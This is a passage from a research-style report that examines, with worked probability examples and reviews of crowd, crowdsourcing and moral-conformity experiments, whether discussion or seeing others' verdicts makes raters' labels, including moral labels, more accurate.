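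10 × 0.81³ × 0.19² + 5 × 0.81⁴ × 0.19 + 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.95

So discussion has to add a little under three percentage points to what a group would achieve by voting. A group of three starts with a wrong majority in 21.6% of cases. It would reach 81% accuracy if discussion corrected about one in eight of these and never talked a correct majority out of its answer.

That requirement is modest, but groups can easily fail to meet it. If one forceful person decides each group's label and is no more accurate than anyone else, each group is right only 70% of the time. The majority of the groups is then right 83.7% of the time, the same as a majority of five people labeling independently, so the other ten people add no accuracy.

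Discussion can help more when raters share errors. In the earlier example of six cases, one of them misleading, the majority of fifteen lone raters was right about 83% of the time. In a misleading case, a group of three has a correct majority only 10.4% of the time, but it has at least one correct member 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If that member could always convince the others, the majority of the five groups would be right in about 91% of all cases. If the groups followed their initial majorities, the figure would stay at about 83%. The gain therefore depends on whether one rater can prove the answer to another, which is easier when the other has overlooked a sentence than when they disagree about the moral weight of the neighbour's request.

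This assumes that the five groups don't influence one another. A single discussion among all fifteen raters would produce one label, which would have to be right 95% of the time to match the lone raters. Large discussions also make it easier for one person to sway everyone. In a simple model, each member either copies a leader, with probability r, or uses their own judgment. Everyone's own judgment, including the leader's, is right 70% of the time. When the leader is wrong, another member is right only if they don't copy and their own judgment is correct, which has probability 0.7(1 − r). This probability falls below one half once r exceeds about 0.29. Above that value, a very large group will be wrong whenever its leader is, even if many of its members use their own judgment.

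In the time a ten-minute discussion takes, the same raters could label many cases alone. Those extra labels are a good use of the time if the raters' errors are independent, but they add little if the raters share most of their errors. In that case, a discussion that exposes a misleading sentence may be worth the time.

### When a case has no correct answer

Applying the theorem to moral questions requires assuming that they have correct answers, which the theorem doesn't establish. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this doesn't require a belief in moral facts independent of all human opinion. A standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough, provided it existed before the group began to decide. But the standard has to be independent of the procedure being tested, so a team can't define the correct label as whatever its raters agree on after discussion and then use the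 theorem to show that discussion finds the correct label.

The theorem doesn't apply if a team wants each rater's considered judgment or the spread of opinion in a population, because there is no single correct label for a majority to find in either case. The correlation formula still holds for a survey of opinion, though. Suppose the team surveys 100 people in twenty groups of five, and discussion produces a correlation of 0.5 between the answers of people in the same group. The 100 answers are worth about 33 independent ones. If 60% of the population would answer "wrong", the typical sampling error grows from about 5 percentage points to 8.5, even if discussion doesn't shift the overall share.

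The problem is often an ambiguous question. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a presidential election, where some voters may be judging who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Raters likewise answer different questions when guidelines don't define "wrong", and the majority vote then mainly shows which interpretation was more popular.

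### Seeing other people's estimates

Several experiments have tested how social influence affects people's answers to numerical questions that researchers can check. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in sessions of twelve and answered each question five times. Depending on the question, between rounds they saw nothing about the other students' answers, the average of the twelve estimates, or every individual estimate. They couldn't talk, and they earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

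The correct number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the students' first guesses was 838 because a few students guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which was 174. The geometric mean gives less weight to very high guesses because it averages the logarithms of the guesses.

Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate became hardly any more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer had to include roughly one more estimate on each side of the middle to enclose the truth than when students saw nothing. Anyone who took the narrow range as a sign of reliability would have been misled, and a team could make the same mistake with labels that raters revised after seeing one another's.

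The title of the paper makes the result sound worse than it was. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates, if errors are squared:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 12. Their mean is 8, so the squared error of the average is 4. Their individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 4, which average 14.7, and their diversity is 10.7. If they see one another's guesses and move to 7, 8 and 9, the average individual squared error falls to 4.7 and diversity to 0.7, but the group's average is no more accurate, because its squared error is still 4.

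Diversity fell in the Zurich experiment while collective error stayed about the same, so individual errors must have fallen too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) notes that a later reanalysis by Farrell confirmed this. This kind of improvement would help a team that keeps one randomly chosen rater's label, but not one that averages all the labels.

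### Who influences whom

Becker also describes an experiment, published in 2017, in which he, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola varied how much influence each person had. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. Participants gave one estimate alone and then revised it twice. Before each revision, those in the network conditions saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

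The experiment had thirteen networks of forty people in which everyone had the same number of connections. Another thirteen networks of the same size each had one randomly chosen person at the center, with far more connections than anyone else. People in eight control groups of forty revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich, but this time the collective estimate also improved. The error of the group mean fell by 10%, that of the median by 12%, and that of the average individual by 23%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3% and the group mean and median did not reliably improve, so a second chance to think can't explain the gains.

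The improvement seems to have come from more accurate participants revising their answers less, which gave them more influence on where the group ended up. Participants with larger initial errors made larger revisions, partly because they started further from their neighbours, but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for that distance.

The networks with a central person had no reliable gain on average. Their estimates moved towards that person's guess. The error of the mean fell by 43% when this pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. The spread shrank by 42%, almost exactly as much as in the equal networks. A narrower spread alone therefore doesn't show whether a group has pooled its knowledge or followed one person.

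### Small groups that talk

The participants in these two experiments exchanged numbers without giving reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 audience members wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again on their own.

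The main comparison uses the 280 five-person groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers, which came from 20 people who had talked in separate groups, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. A single group's answer had no such advantage over the average of its members' first answers.

Averaging the guesses of 1,400 people already cancels nearly all of their individual errors. The remaining error is mostly shared, such as a common tendency to guess too low, and adding more people won't remove it. The groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first guesses, so discussion had reduced some of the shared error that averaging can't remove.

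On the four questions that nobody discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tested whether the groups were applying a simple rule, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules the researchers tested. In a laboratory repetition with 100 students in groups of five, participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" the highest rating as a description of how they had reached agreement. People may describe their own discussions too favorably, but the comparison with the rules also suggests that the groups reasoned together. The average of four group answers from the laboratory was also more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium.

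Discussion brought members of the same group closer together while pushing different groups further apart. Navajas and colleagues therefore compared using the revised individual answers of everyone in a few groups with using those of one person from each of many groups. The second method reduced error by a further 26% on average. The correlation formula would predict this, since two people who have just talked share more errors than two who haven't.

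The final individual answers were also more accurate overall than the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. This somewhat supports having raters relabel privately after discussion, rather than collecting only each group's consensus.

### Why the results do not conflict

In all three experiments, influence brought people's answers closer together. Its effect on the collective answer varied, and much of that variation comes from what people exchanged, what their initial answers were and how the researchers combined the results.

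The results from Lorenz's experiment and the equal networks differ less than they seem to. Collective error in Zurich fell slightly, especially when students saw the group's average. Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he and his colleagues found. But the improvement may not be reliable. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, seeing others' estimates made individuals more accurate but did not noticeably improve the group average.

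*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) simulates people who are drawn towards one another's opinions, and its simulations reproduce earlier experimental results. It concludes that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd's first guesses are. If the average guess is already correct, influence can't improve it. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) warn that if most people are wrong in the same direction, sharing estimates can make their answers cluster more tightly around the wrong one.

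Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested this idea by reanalyzing four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with similar influence for everyone when first guesses were spread fairly evenly around their center, and with more influence for some people when a few guesses were much higher than the rest. A plain average gives those high guesses considerable weight, whereas a randomly chosen leader probably didn't make one of them. Open discussion usually gives more influence to people who talk more or are more persuasive, which may partly explain why it helped with the skewed guesses typical of such questions.

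In Buenos Aires, people could explain how they had reached a number, which the students in Zurich could not. Hundreds of groups also talked separately, so one group's mistake didn't affect the others. Discussion reduced independence within each group, but the averaging relied on independence between groups. The result might have been very different if the whole auditorium had held one debate.

Applying these findings to moral labels is risky. In the equal networks, influence helped because people who were wrong were more willing to change their answers. A rater who refuses to reconsider whether borrowing the ladder was wrong may have seen something the others missed, or may just be stubborn. When Navajas and others studied groups discussing moral questions in 2019, they had no true answers to check the results against.

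Moral labels are also often a choice between two answers. People who guess 300 and 700 can compromise on 500, but "wrong" and "not wrong" have no midpoint where opposite errors could cancel. Becker notes that confidence tends to go with accuracy in numerical estimates, but that for yes-or-no questions this seems to hold only when the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, its members may be more confident, and exchanging answers may entrench the mistake. He found no experiments on how simple exchanges of yes-or-no answers affect group accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two factual claims before and after reading a debate between AI systems. Of the ways they tried to combine several people's judgments, a weighted vote was the most accurate, rising from 45.8% to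 65.3%.

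## Crowd workers who discussed text labels

In several crowdsourcing experiments, paid workers chose a label for a short text, then read or discussed arguments for a different label. Moral labeling with discussion is similar, because raters usually choose between a few fixed answers and exchange reasons as well as answers. None of the texts in the experiments posed a moral question, but many had an answer key, so the researchers could check whether the arguments made labels more accurate or only more alike.

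### MicroTalk and Cicero

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. Under the task's rules, working in a city doesn't count as living there, but holding national office counts as living in the country. Each worker answered, wrote a justification, and then read an argument for the opposite answer by an earlier worker. The worker could then change their answer.

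Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time, and those who went through all three steps ended at 71%. Workers who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time before they reconsidered, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on reading anyone else's argument. Writing a reason may have made them think harder, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the extra work put off careless workers.

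When the researchers combined several workers' answers, the full procedure was right 84% of the time. On the same budget, independent answers were right 58% of the time with a majority vote and 64% with a method that also estimates each worker's reliability. The 84% depended on a filter that kept only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications. Drapeau and colleagues had added a filter because, in an early prototype, almost as many workers dropped a correct answer because of a bad argument as adopted one because of a good argument. The correct answer to all twenty test sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would also have raised their scores.

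The researchers also wrote some counter-arguments, which persuaded workers to change their answer 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. But the share of changes that ended at the correct answer was about the same, so workers were no better at resisting the researchers' wrong arguments.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the written counter-argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. Workers could chat with several partners in turn, so one person with the right answer could persuade many others. Workers first had to pass a test on the rules and practise telling good justifications from bad ones. On sentences like those in MicroTalk, live argument raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who only read a counter-argument. On a word-association puzzle with seven to ten options,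 twelve workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

Workers spent an average of 225 seconds on each chat about a sentence, compared with 14 seconds on reconsidering after a written argument. Workers who had chatted were not reliably better at judging new sentences on their own. Chen and colleagues recommend using argument only for the hardest tasks, such as making difficult test sets, where accuracy matters more than cost.

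Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, found similar benefits when pairs of workers labeled images, read distorted text or transcribed audio. The workers answered alone, talked for two minutes and then updated their answers. In the chat logs, most workers told their partner something he or she had not noticed or did not know. These tasks are close to the intellective end of Laughlin's scale.

### Groups with one dissenter

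Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, added a more subjective task and let workers conclude that they could not settle a disagreement. They recruited 316 American workers on Mechanical Turk for their main experiment. The more objective task again concerned relations between people and places. For example, one sentence said that Litvinenko had died of polonium poisoning in his home in London, and workers decided whether it expressed that he had lived there. The other task was to decide whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. They chose forty short reviews on which the raters of an earlier dataset had split three to two.

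As expected, workers disagreed more about sarcasm. Average disagreement was equivalent to about a 72–28 split on the reviews and an 85–15 split on the sentences.

The procedure had four stages, which started an hour apart and took about fifteen minutes each. In stage A, each worker labeled ten texts alone, highlighted the words that supported each answer and predicted how many people would agree. The system then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. In stage B, the group members explained their labels in a text chat under pseudonyms. In stage C, each member had to add at least one more comment before choosing a final label alone. They could keep their first answer, switch to the other one or choose "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' new answers until stage D, when workers also explained why they thought the group had or had not agreed.

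Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved only if every member of the group ended on the same one of the two original labels. A group that unanimously chose "irresolvable" had therefore not resolved the case. A group could resolve a case by agreeing on a wrong label, or on a label for a question that had no right answer.

Workers earned $1 for each stage and a $2 bonus for completing all four, or about $6 for an hour's work. Those with fewer than ten disagreements to discuss labeled extra texts instead, so nobody could save effort by giving answers that others were likely to share. This is a useful precaution for any team that discusses only disputed cases.

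Some workers did not return for the later stages. Of 418 groups, the researchers excluded 110 that had too few active members or had lost their only dissenter. Of the 308 they kept, 206 were still split two against one, and 102 had lost a member of the majority, which left one against one.

### Accuracy improved only with discussion

To test whether the discussion itself mattered, the researchers ran two other versions of the procedure. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their labels without learning anything about other people's answers. In the other, 26 workers saw who had agreed and disagreed with them but could not talk. Neither group did detectably better than workers had done at first. Workers who discussed the texts scored higher than both groups, and higher than workers had scored in stage A.

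This is good evidence that the arguments helped. If workers had improved simply by looking again, or by treating other people's votes as evidence, the other versions should have worked too. But those versions had only 24 and 26 workers, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from either. The comparison also covers only the 25 sentences with an answer key, which were about people and places. The reported test implies about 119 individual scores across all conditions, so the result for discussion comes from far fewer than 316 workers.

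The score was F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of a worker's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the worker finds. If a worker answers "yes" to ten sentences, six of them correctly, and there were eight to find, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, and

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", because they considered these neither right nor wrong. A worker could therefore raise her score by changing her wrong answers to "irresolvable" instead of correcting them. This probably had little effect, because workers seldom used the option.

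A later count suggests a much smaller improvement. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) used the public dataset from this experiment as a benchmark for a language model that questions raters in a Socratic style. Across 1,003 pooled labels on 21 of the sentences, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.9%, or by about 17 labels. Some of these labels never went to discussion because workers hardly disagreed about the text, so the figure understates the effect of discussion on disputed cases, but most of the mistakes still remained afterward.

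A small net gain can also result from larger changes in opposite directions. Across the whole relation task, workers switched between the two original labels 7.6% of the time. If they did so equally often on these 21 sentences, about 77 labels changed. A net gain of 17 would then mean that discussion corrected about 47 wrong labels and made about 30 right ones wrong, a less even split than in the MicroTalk prototype.

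The sentences were unusually hard, since workers were wrong more often than right before they talked. Discussion therefore had more room to help than it would with the clear-cut scenarios in ETHICS.

### Which disagreements the groups resolved

After the discussion, workers chose from a list of reasons for the disagreement. The reasons included different definitions, missing context or contradictory evidence in the text, a detail that was easy to miss, and personal taste. Schaekermann and colleagues then used a statistical model to see which groups had resolved their cases. They focused on the ten most ambiguous texts in each task, which up to sixteen separate groups discussed.

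Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members called the case subjective. In the model, going from no members to all members giving this reason multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−2.16), or about 0.115. A group with an even chance of agreeing would have its chance cut to about 10%:

0.115 / (1 + 0.115) ≈ 0.10

The chance would be about 19% if everyone instead blamed a fuzzy definition, and also about 19% if everyone blamed contradictory evidence.

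Workers gave these reasons after they had argued and chosen their final labels, so the reasons may partly be explanations of the outcome. Someone who has just failed to persuade two strangers may decide that the question is a matter of taste, and someone who has succeeded may decide that it had an answer. The reasons may therefore be unreliable for sorting cases into those worth discussing and those that people will never settle.

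After adjusting for the other factors in the model, groups resolved disagreements about sarcasm at least as readily as disagreements about people and places. The estimated difference favored sarcasm, but not reliably. Workers nevertheless reported that the written definition had helped them settle the cases about people and places, and that not having one had made sarcasm harder to settle. Groups can evidently agree on a subjective label without a definition, so agreement doesn't show that a question has a demonstrable answer.

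Pairs that started one against one were more likely to agree than groups of three that started two against one. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that three people find it harder to communicate and coordinate. A group of three also has one more person who can remain unconvinced or choose "irresolvable". The pairs existed only because someone had dropped out, so this comparison was not a planned experiment.

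Surprisingly, groups were less likely to agree when their members participated more equally. The researchers measured equality by dividing the number of words from a group's least active member by the number from its most active member. Among relation cases that groups resolved and that had an answer key, more equal groups were also less likely to be right.

This doesn't show that a team should let one person dominate. If one worker points out a clause that the others missed, the others may just write "good point" and correct their labels. A confusing sentence is more likely to keep everyone arguing and still leave them with the wrong answer. The difficulty of the text, or how easily one person could explain it, would produce the pattern in both cases. The result for correct answers also only just reached statistical significance. Still, the pattern does mean that a team can't treat a balanced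 transcript as proof of a good discussion.

Workers who said that the case needed more expertise tended to be in groups that agreed on the wrong answer. This is a more useful warning sign, because a group that thinks it lacks expertise can pass the case to a specialist. Groups that blamed missing context were more often right. The guidelines told workers not to fill gaps with their own assumptions, so noticing a gap in the sentence may have led them to the correct label.

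### Did the procedure discourage groupthink?

Schaekermann and colleagues checked for groupthink, which they defined as a tendency for members to follow the majority blindly. In about half of the 136 groups that started two against one, all three members ended on the majority's answer. In the rest, they ended on the dissenter's answer or did not agree. The researchers found no significant difference between how often groups ended on the majority's answer and how often they did not (p = 0.44), and took this as evidence against groupthink.

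Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The test result fits a split of 73 groups to 63, but the paper does not report which outcome was more common. With so few groups, the majority's underlying success rate could plausibly be between about 38% and 62%.

A bigger problem is that the test counts groups where the dissenter won together with groups that stayed divided. Suppose the majority won in 68 of the 136 groups, the dissenter persuaded the others in 8, and 60 stayed divided. The test would show an even split, but the majority would have won 68 of the 76 cases that groups resolved, or 89%. The test also appears to combine the two tasks. Majorities might usually have won on sarcasm and often lost on the relation cases, where a dissenter could point to a written rule.

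A majority victory also does not always mean that someone gave way under pressure, since the majority may have had the better argument. To show that the procedure discouraged groupthink, the researchers would have needed to compare it with discussion that lacked its safeguards, for example in groups that had to announce a joint label. Neither of their other versions included discussion.

The pay may even have encouraged dissenters to give in. Workers could earn an extra $0.50 for each disputed case if everyone in the group chose the correct answer, and "irresolvable" could be the correct answer. Few cases had an answer key, so in the end the researchers paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two original labels, correct or not.

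The later change can't have influenced workers who knew only about the original offer, but that offer already required unanimity. A dissenter who expected the other two to keep their label couldn't earn the bonus by holding out, even if she was right, but could earn it by joining them if they were right. Her only reasons to hold out were honesty and the hope of persuading them. With ten disputed cases, a worker could in principle have earned $5 this way, almost as much as the basic pay for the whole session. Conformity roughly doubled when Deutsch and Gerard offered groups a prize for accuracy.

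The procedure also included protections against pressure. Workers used pseudonyms, chose their final labels individually and could not see whether the others had changed their minds. A dissenter could therefore keep her label without defending it again, though she might still have felt that she was costing two strangers money.

Workers in Khadar and colleagues' study changed only 104 of 3,320 labels, or about 3%, to "irresolvable", the option meant to relieve the pressure to agree. The 3,320 labels include some that workers never discussed, so the share among disputed cases must have been higher. Workers who hoped for a bonus may have had little reason to choose "irresolvable" if they doubted that the researchers would accept it as the correct answer. A team that wants to know when raters remain divided should pay them the same whether they agree or not.

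### What carries over to moral labels

Corrections of missed details should carry over well to moral judgments. Workers who had reached agreement described others pointing out something they had overlooked in the sentence or wrongly assumed. Other raters could likewise correct someone who had skimmed the ladder story.

Raters are unlikely to notice such mistakes by themselves. Before the discussion, workers predicted in fewer than 1% of cases that most people would disagree with them. On the relation task, their predictions of whether people would largely agree scored 61% for accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. On sarcasm, they did no better than chance. A team should therefore collect several independent labels to find the cases that need discussion, rather than rely on raters to flag them.

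Discussion can also reveal an unclear definition, but it is an expensive way to fix one. After discussing the reviews, 43% of workers said that people might have had different definitions of sarcasm, and 28% said the equivalent about the relation task. Each group may settle on a different definition, so the team running the task still has to clarify its guidelines for everyone. For Cicero, Chen and colleagues rewrote their instructions as five rules with short names, which workers cited in 70% of their discussions.

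Raters' arguments may be worth keeping. Schaekermann's later doctoral thesis, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, moved from crowd workers to medical experts. In one experiment, ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading specialists' deliberations. A moral dataset that included raters' arguments would let its users see whether a unanimous label came from a corrected misreading or from a dispute about how much a request matters.

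The 2018 experiment can't show whether discussion improves judgment on the evaluative part of a moral case. Its accuracy results come only from the relation task, which had written rules. The more subjective sarcasm task had no answer key, so its results show when groups agreed but not whether they understood the reviews better.

Even sarcasm is easier to check than a moral judgment, because someone could in principle ask the reviewer what he meant, while there is nobody to ask whether taking the ladder was wrong. The public dataset allows a more modest test that would also suit moral cases. Many groups discussed the same ambiguous reviews, so researchers could check whether groups that started with opposite majorities tended to end on the same label.

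## Raters who see others' moral verdicts without the reasons

In a discussion, raters learn both how others would label a case and why. An experiment that shows people only the verdicts isolates the effect of knowing how others would label it. Nobody can correct a misreading of the ladder story or explain why the neighbour's request matters, so any change in judgment has to come from seeing the others' verdicts. Labeling interfaces that display earlier votes put raters in the same position. Schaekermann and colleagues also showed some workers only the votes, but that group was small and judged no moral cases.

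### 135 disputes from Reddit

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, ran a much larger experiment with moral cases. They used 135 personal disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were at fault. In one dispute, the poster had not told their partner about being a millionaire. Commenters can also answer that everybody or nobody is to blame, so the researchers sorted the 54,827 verdicts, about 400 per dispute, by whether they found the poster at fault, alone or with others. They chose many divided cases, and in 105 of the 135 the smaller side had at least 30% of the verdicts.

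The researchers also used a language model to rate how certain each commenter sounded. They defined group certainty as the share of commenters on each side who sounded fully certain.

The 2,159 participants, recruited online, each judged two disputes. For each dispute, they gave a verdict and rated their confidence on a four-point scale, looked at a display, and then gave both answers again. One group saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed with their own verdict. A second group saw how certain each side was, but not how large it was. A third group saw both. A control group chose a topic label for the dispute and learned nothing about other people's views.

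Chen and colleagues counted an answer as weakened if the participant switched verdicts, or kept the same verdict but became less confident. They counted it as strengthened if the participant kept the same verdict and became more confident.

| Display | Switched verdict | Kept verdict, less confident | Total weakened | Strengthened, if confidence could rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
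| Split | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Certainty | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The strengthening rates in the last column cover only 1,924 of the 4,318 answers, since in the rest participants had already chosen the highest confidence level. Because the denominators differ, these rates can't be compared directly with the weakening rates.

Showing people how others' verdicts split tripled how often their own judgments weakened, but a dataset that records only verdicts would capture only the switches. Switches rose from 3.2% to 8.9% of answers, or about one extra in every eighteen. Adding certainty to the split lowered switches to 5.2% but hardly changed how often people kept their verdict with less confidence.

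### Minorities with confident allies

Most of the weakening came from people who learned that they were outnumbered. When Chen and colleagues showed participants only how commenters' verdicts were split, those in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time and those in the majority 7.9%, not far above the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, raising the share of commenters on the other side from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds of weakening by e^(4.52 × 0.4), or about six.

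When participants saw only certainty, they weakened more often if the other side sounded more certain than their own (18.5%, versus 5.3% otherwise). When they saw both kinds of information, they still weakened less when their own side was more certain, but their opponents' certainty no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist the majority, and point out that the same confidence could keep a mistaken judgment from being corrected.

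The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Minority participants who saw both displays weakened 18.1% of the time if their side was at least as certain as the majority, clearly less than the 27.3% for minorities who saw only the split. But if their side was less certain, they still weakened only 20.3% of the time, and that 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. Seeing a second set of figures may have distracted both groups from being outnumbered. The estimated effects of allies' and opponents' certainty also overlap too much to show that one mattered more than the other.

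The researchers took the certainty figures within each display from real comments instead of assigning them at random. A minority that sounded confident may therefore have had a better case, which participants could have recognised for themselves.

### Answering aloud after a unanimous group

Chen's participants answered privately and never met the commenters. Most earlier studies of moral conformity also presented other people's answers in writing, but some had participants answer in front of a group, a procedure Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s. Asch used a line-judging task like Deutsch and Gerard's. His participants answered aloud after confederates who all gave the same wrong answer, and they went along with it in about a third of trials.

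Kundu and Cummins applied this procedure to moral dilemmas, asking participants to decide whether actions were permissible, either alone or aloud among confederates. According to the summary in *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), participants' judgments moved towards those of the confederates for both permissible and impermissible actions.

Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, moved the experiment to Zoom. Their 120 participants answered twelve dilemmas aloud with their cameras on, either with only the experimenter present or after four confederates. On eight of the dilemmas, the confederates unanimously gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. A larger share of participants gave that answer in the group condition on all eight, by about 14 percentage points on average, but the difference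 was statistically significant on only four. One dilemma asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. None of the participants who answered without the group said yes, compared with 15% of those who first heard four people say yes.

The Zoom experiment shows that people say different things in front of a unanimous group. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the researchers collected no private judgments before or after the meeting.

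In the first study by Bocian and colleagues, 103 students in Poland read about twenty people who had done something mildly objectionable, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema. The students privately judged online whether each was mainly a good or a bad person. About two weeks later, they answered again aloud in a laboratory, after three confederates who always gave the opposite of the student's earlier answer. Students switched to the confederates' answer 43% of the time.

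In a second study, 138 students in Britain wore virtual-reality headsets and sat with three avatars. Everyone's answers were again public, this time on a virtual whiteboard. Students switched 30% of the time if told that people controlled the avatars and 26% if told that an AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Not all of these switches were due to the group. There was no control group that answered twice without hearing others' verdicts, and since the confederates always took the opposite side, every spontaneous change of mind counted as conformity. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, citing correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over six to eight days. But if a yes-or-no question splits people evenly both times, a correlation of r means that a share of (1 − r)/2 change their answer, which is 15% to 20% at these correlations. If the students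 changed their minds about that often on their own, the confederates would account for only around 25 of the 43 percentage points, and for much less in virtual reality. The true figure is uncertain because the researchers chose ambiguous behaviour, on which people may change their minds more often.

The study's significance tests don't help here because they compare the number of switches from "good" to "bad" with the number from "bad" to "good", while the confederates pushed each student away from whichever answer he or she had given. For a cheerleader who booed her own school's team, 56 of 103 students switched, more than for all but two of the other characters. The result was not significant, presumably because similar numbers switched in each direction.

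### Convictions that hold

People conform more on some moral questions than on others. In the first of Bocian's studies, students switched 32% of the time when someone had caused harm, compared with 46% to 52% for unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority or violations of purity. The pattern was less clear in virtual reality. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, found that people conformed even when judging moral norms, but Bocian and colleagues report that participants in that study conformed less on these than on social conventions and standards of decency. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* likewise reports that people tend to conform less when more important values are involved.

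Psychologists use the term moral conviction for an attitude that someone experiences as a matter of objective right and wrong. According to *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (2025), strong convictions are "surprisingly resistant to social influence". One possible explanation in the paper is that people see their moral beliefs as part of who they are, so giving one up would feel like no longer being themselves. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which people kept strongly moralized attitudes when a majority disagreed.

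This is compatible with the Reddit results. A person can judge, without deep conviction, that somebody was wrong to hide a fortune from a partner. Chen and colleagues found that participants who began at the highest confidence level had 46% lower odds of weakening than those who began at the lowest, though the study didn't measure conviction.

Showing raters each other's votes may change which dissenters remain as well as how many. Raters with strong convictions will tend to keep their labels, while those with tentative objections are more likely to drop them. The tentative objections may be the better ones, since a strong conviction can rest on prejudice as easily as on a good reason.

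### Pressure or evidence?

A rater who changes their verdict after seeing that most people disagree may be yielding to pressure or reasonably treating the votes as evidence. Several features of an experiment can help distinguish the two.

Whether raters conform may depend partly on whether other people will see their answers. In a version of Asch's experiment in which people heard the group but wrote their own answers privately, they almost never went along with it, according to a psychology textbook published by Macmillan. Lisciandra's experiment made a similar comparison with moral questions. As Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe it, people conformed when they answered aloud among confederates, but not when they read the confederates' answers on a screen and replied by computer. The confederates' answers gave people the same information in both cases, which suggests that they conformed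 because of social pressure.

Chen's participants, however, did change their answers, even though they responded on a screen with no group present. The study was large enough to detect small effects, and a verdict from hundreds of commenters may influence people more than one from a few strangers. Pressure could still have played a part, because people may dislike being in a minority even when nobody else knows. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the figures, since they were asked the same question again right after seeing them, a hint the control group did not have.

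Someone who treats votes as evidence should become more confident on learning that most people agree with her. Pressure to conform gives her no obvious reason to do so, because she already fits in. In Chen's experiment, all three displays made people more likely to gain confidence, and participants in the majority did so more often than those in the minority. This favours the view that participants treated votes as evidence, though some of the gain may just be the comfort of having company. Most participants who mentioned the figures in their optional explanations treated them as relevant. One wrote that a split of "almost 50/50 leaves me a little uncertain". Others rejected the figures outright, including one who wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

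If people treat votes as evidence, they should care where the votes came from. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pryor, Perfors and Howe in which even arbitrary norms influenced moral decisions, which is hard to defend as a use of evidence. In an online experiment on cheating described by Villeval, how much people resisted revising their beliefs about moral norms depended partly on whether the judgments came from people who shared their politics. This could reflect either use of evidence or conformity, because we may trust people like ourselves more and also care more about fitting in with them.

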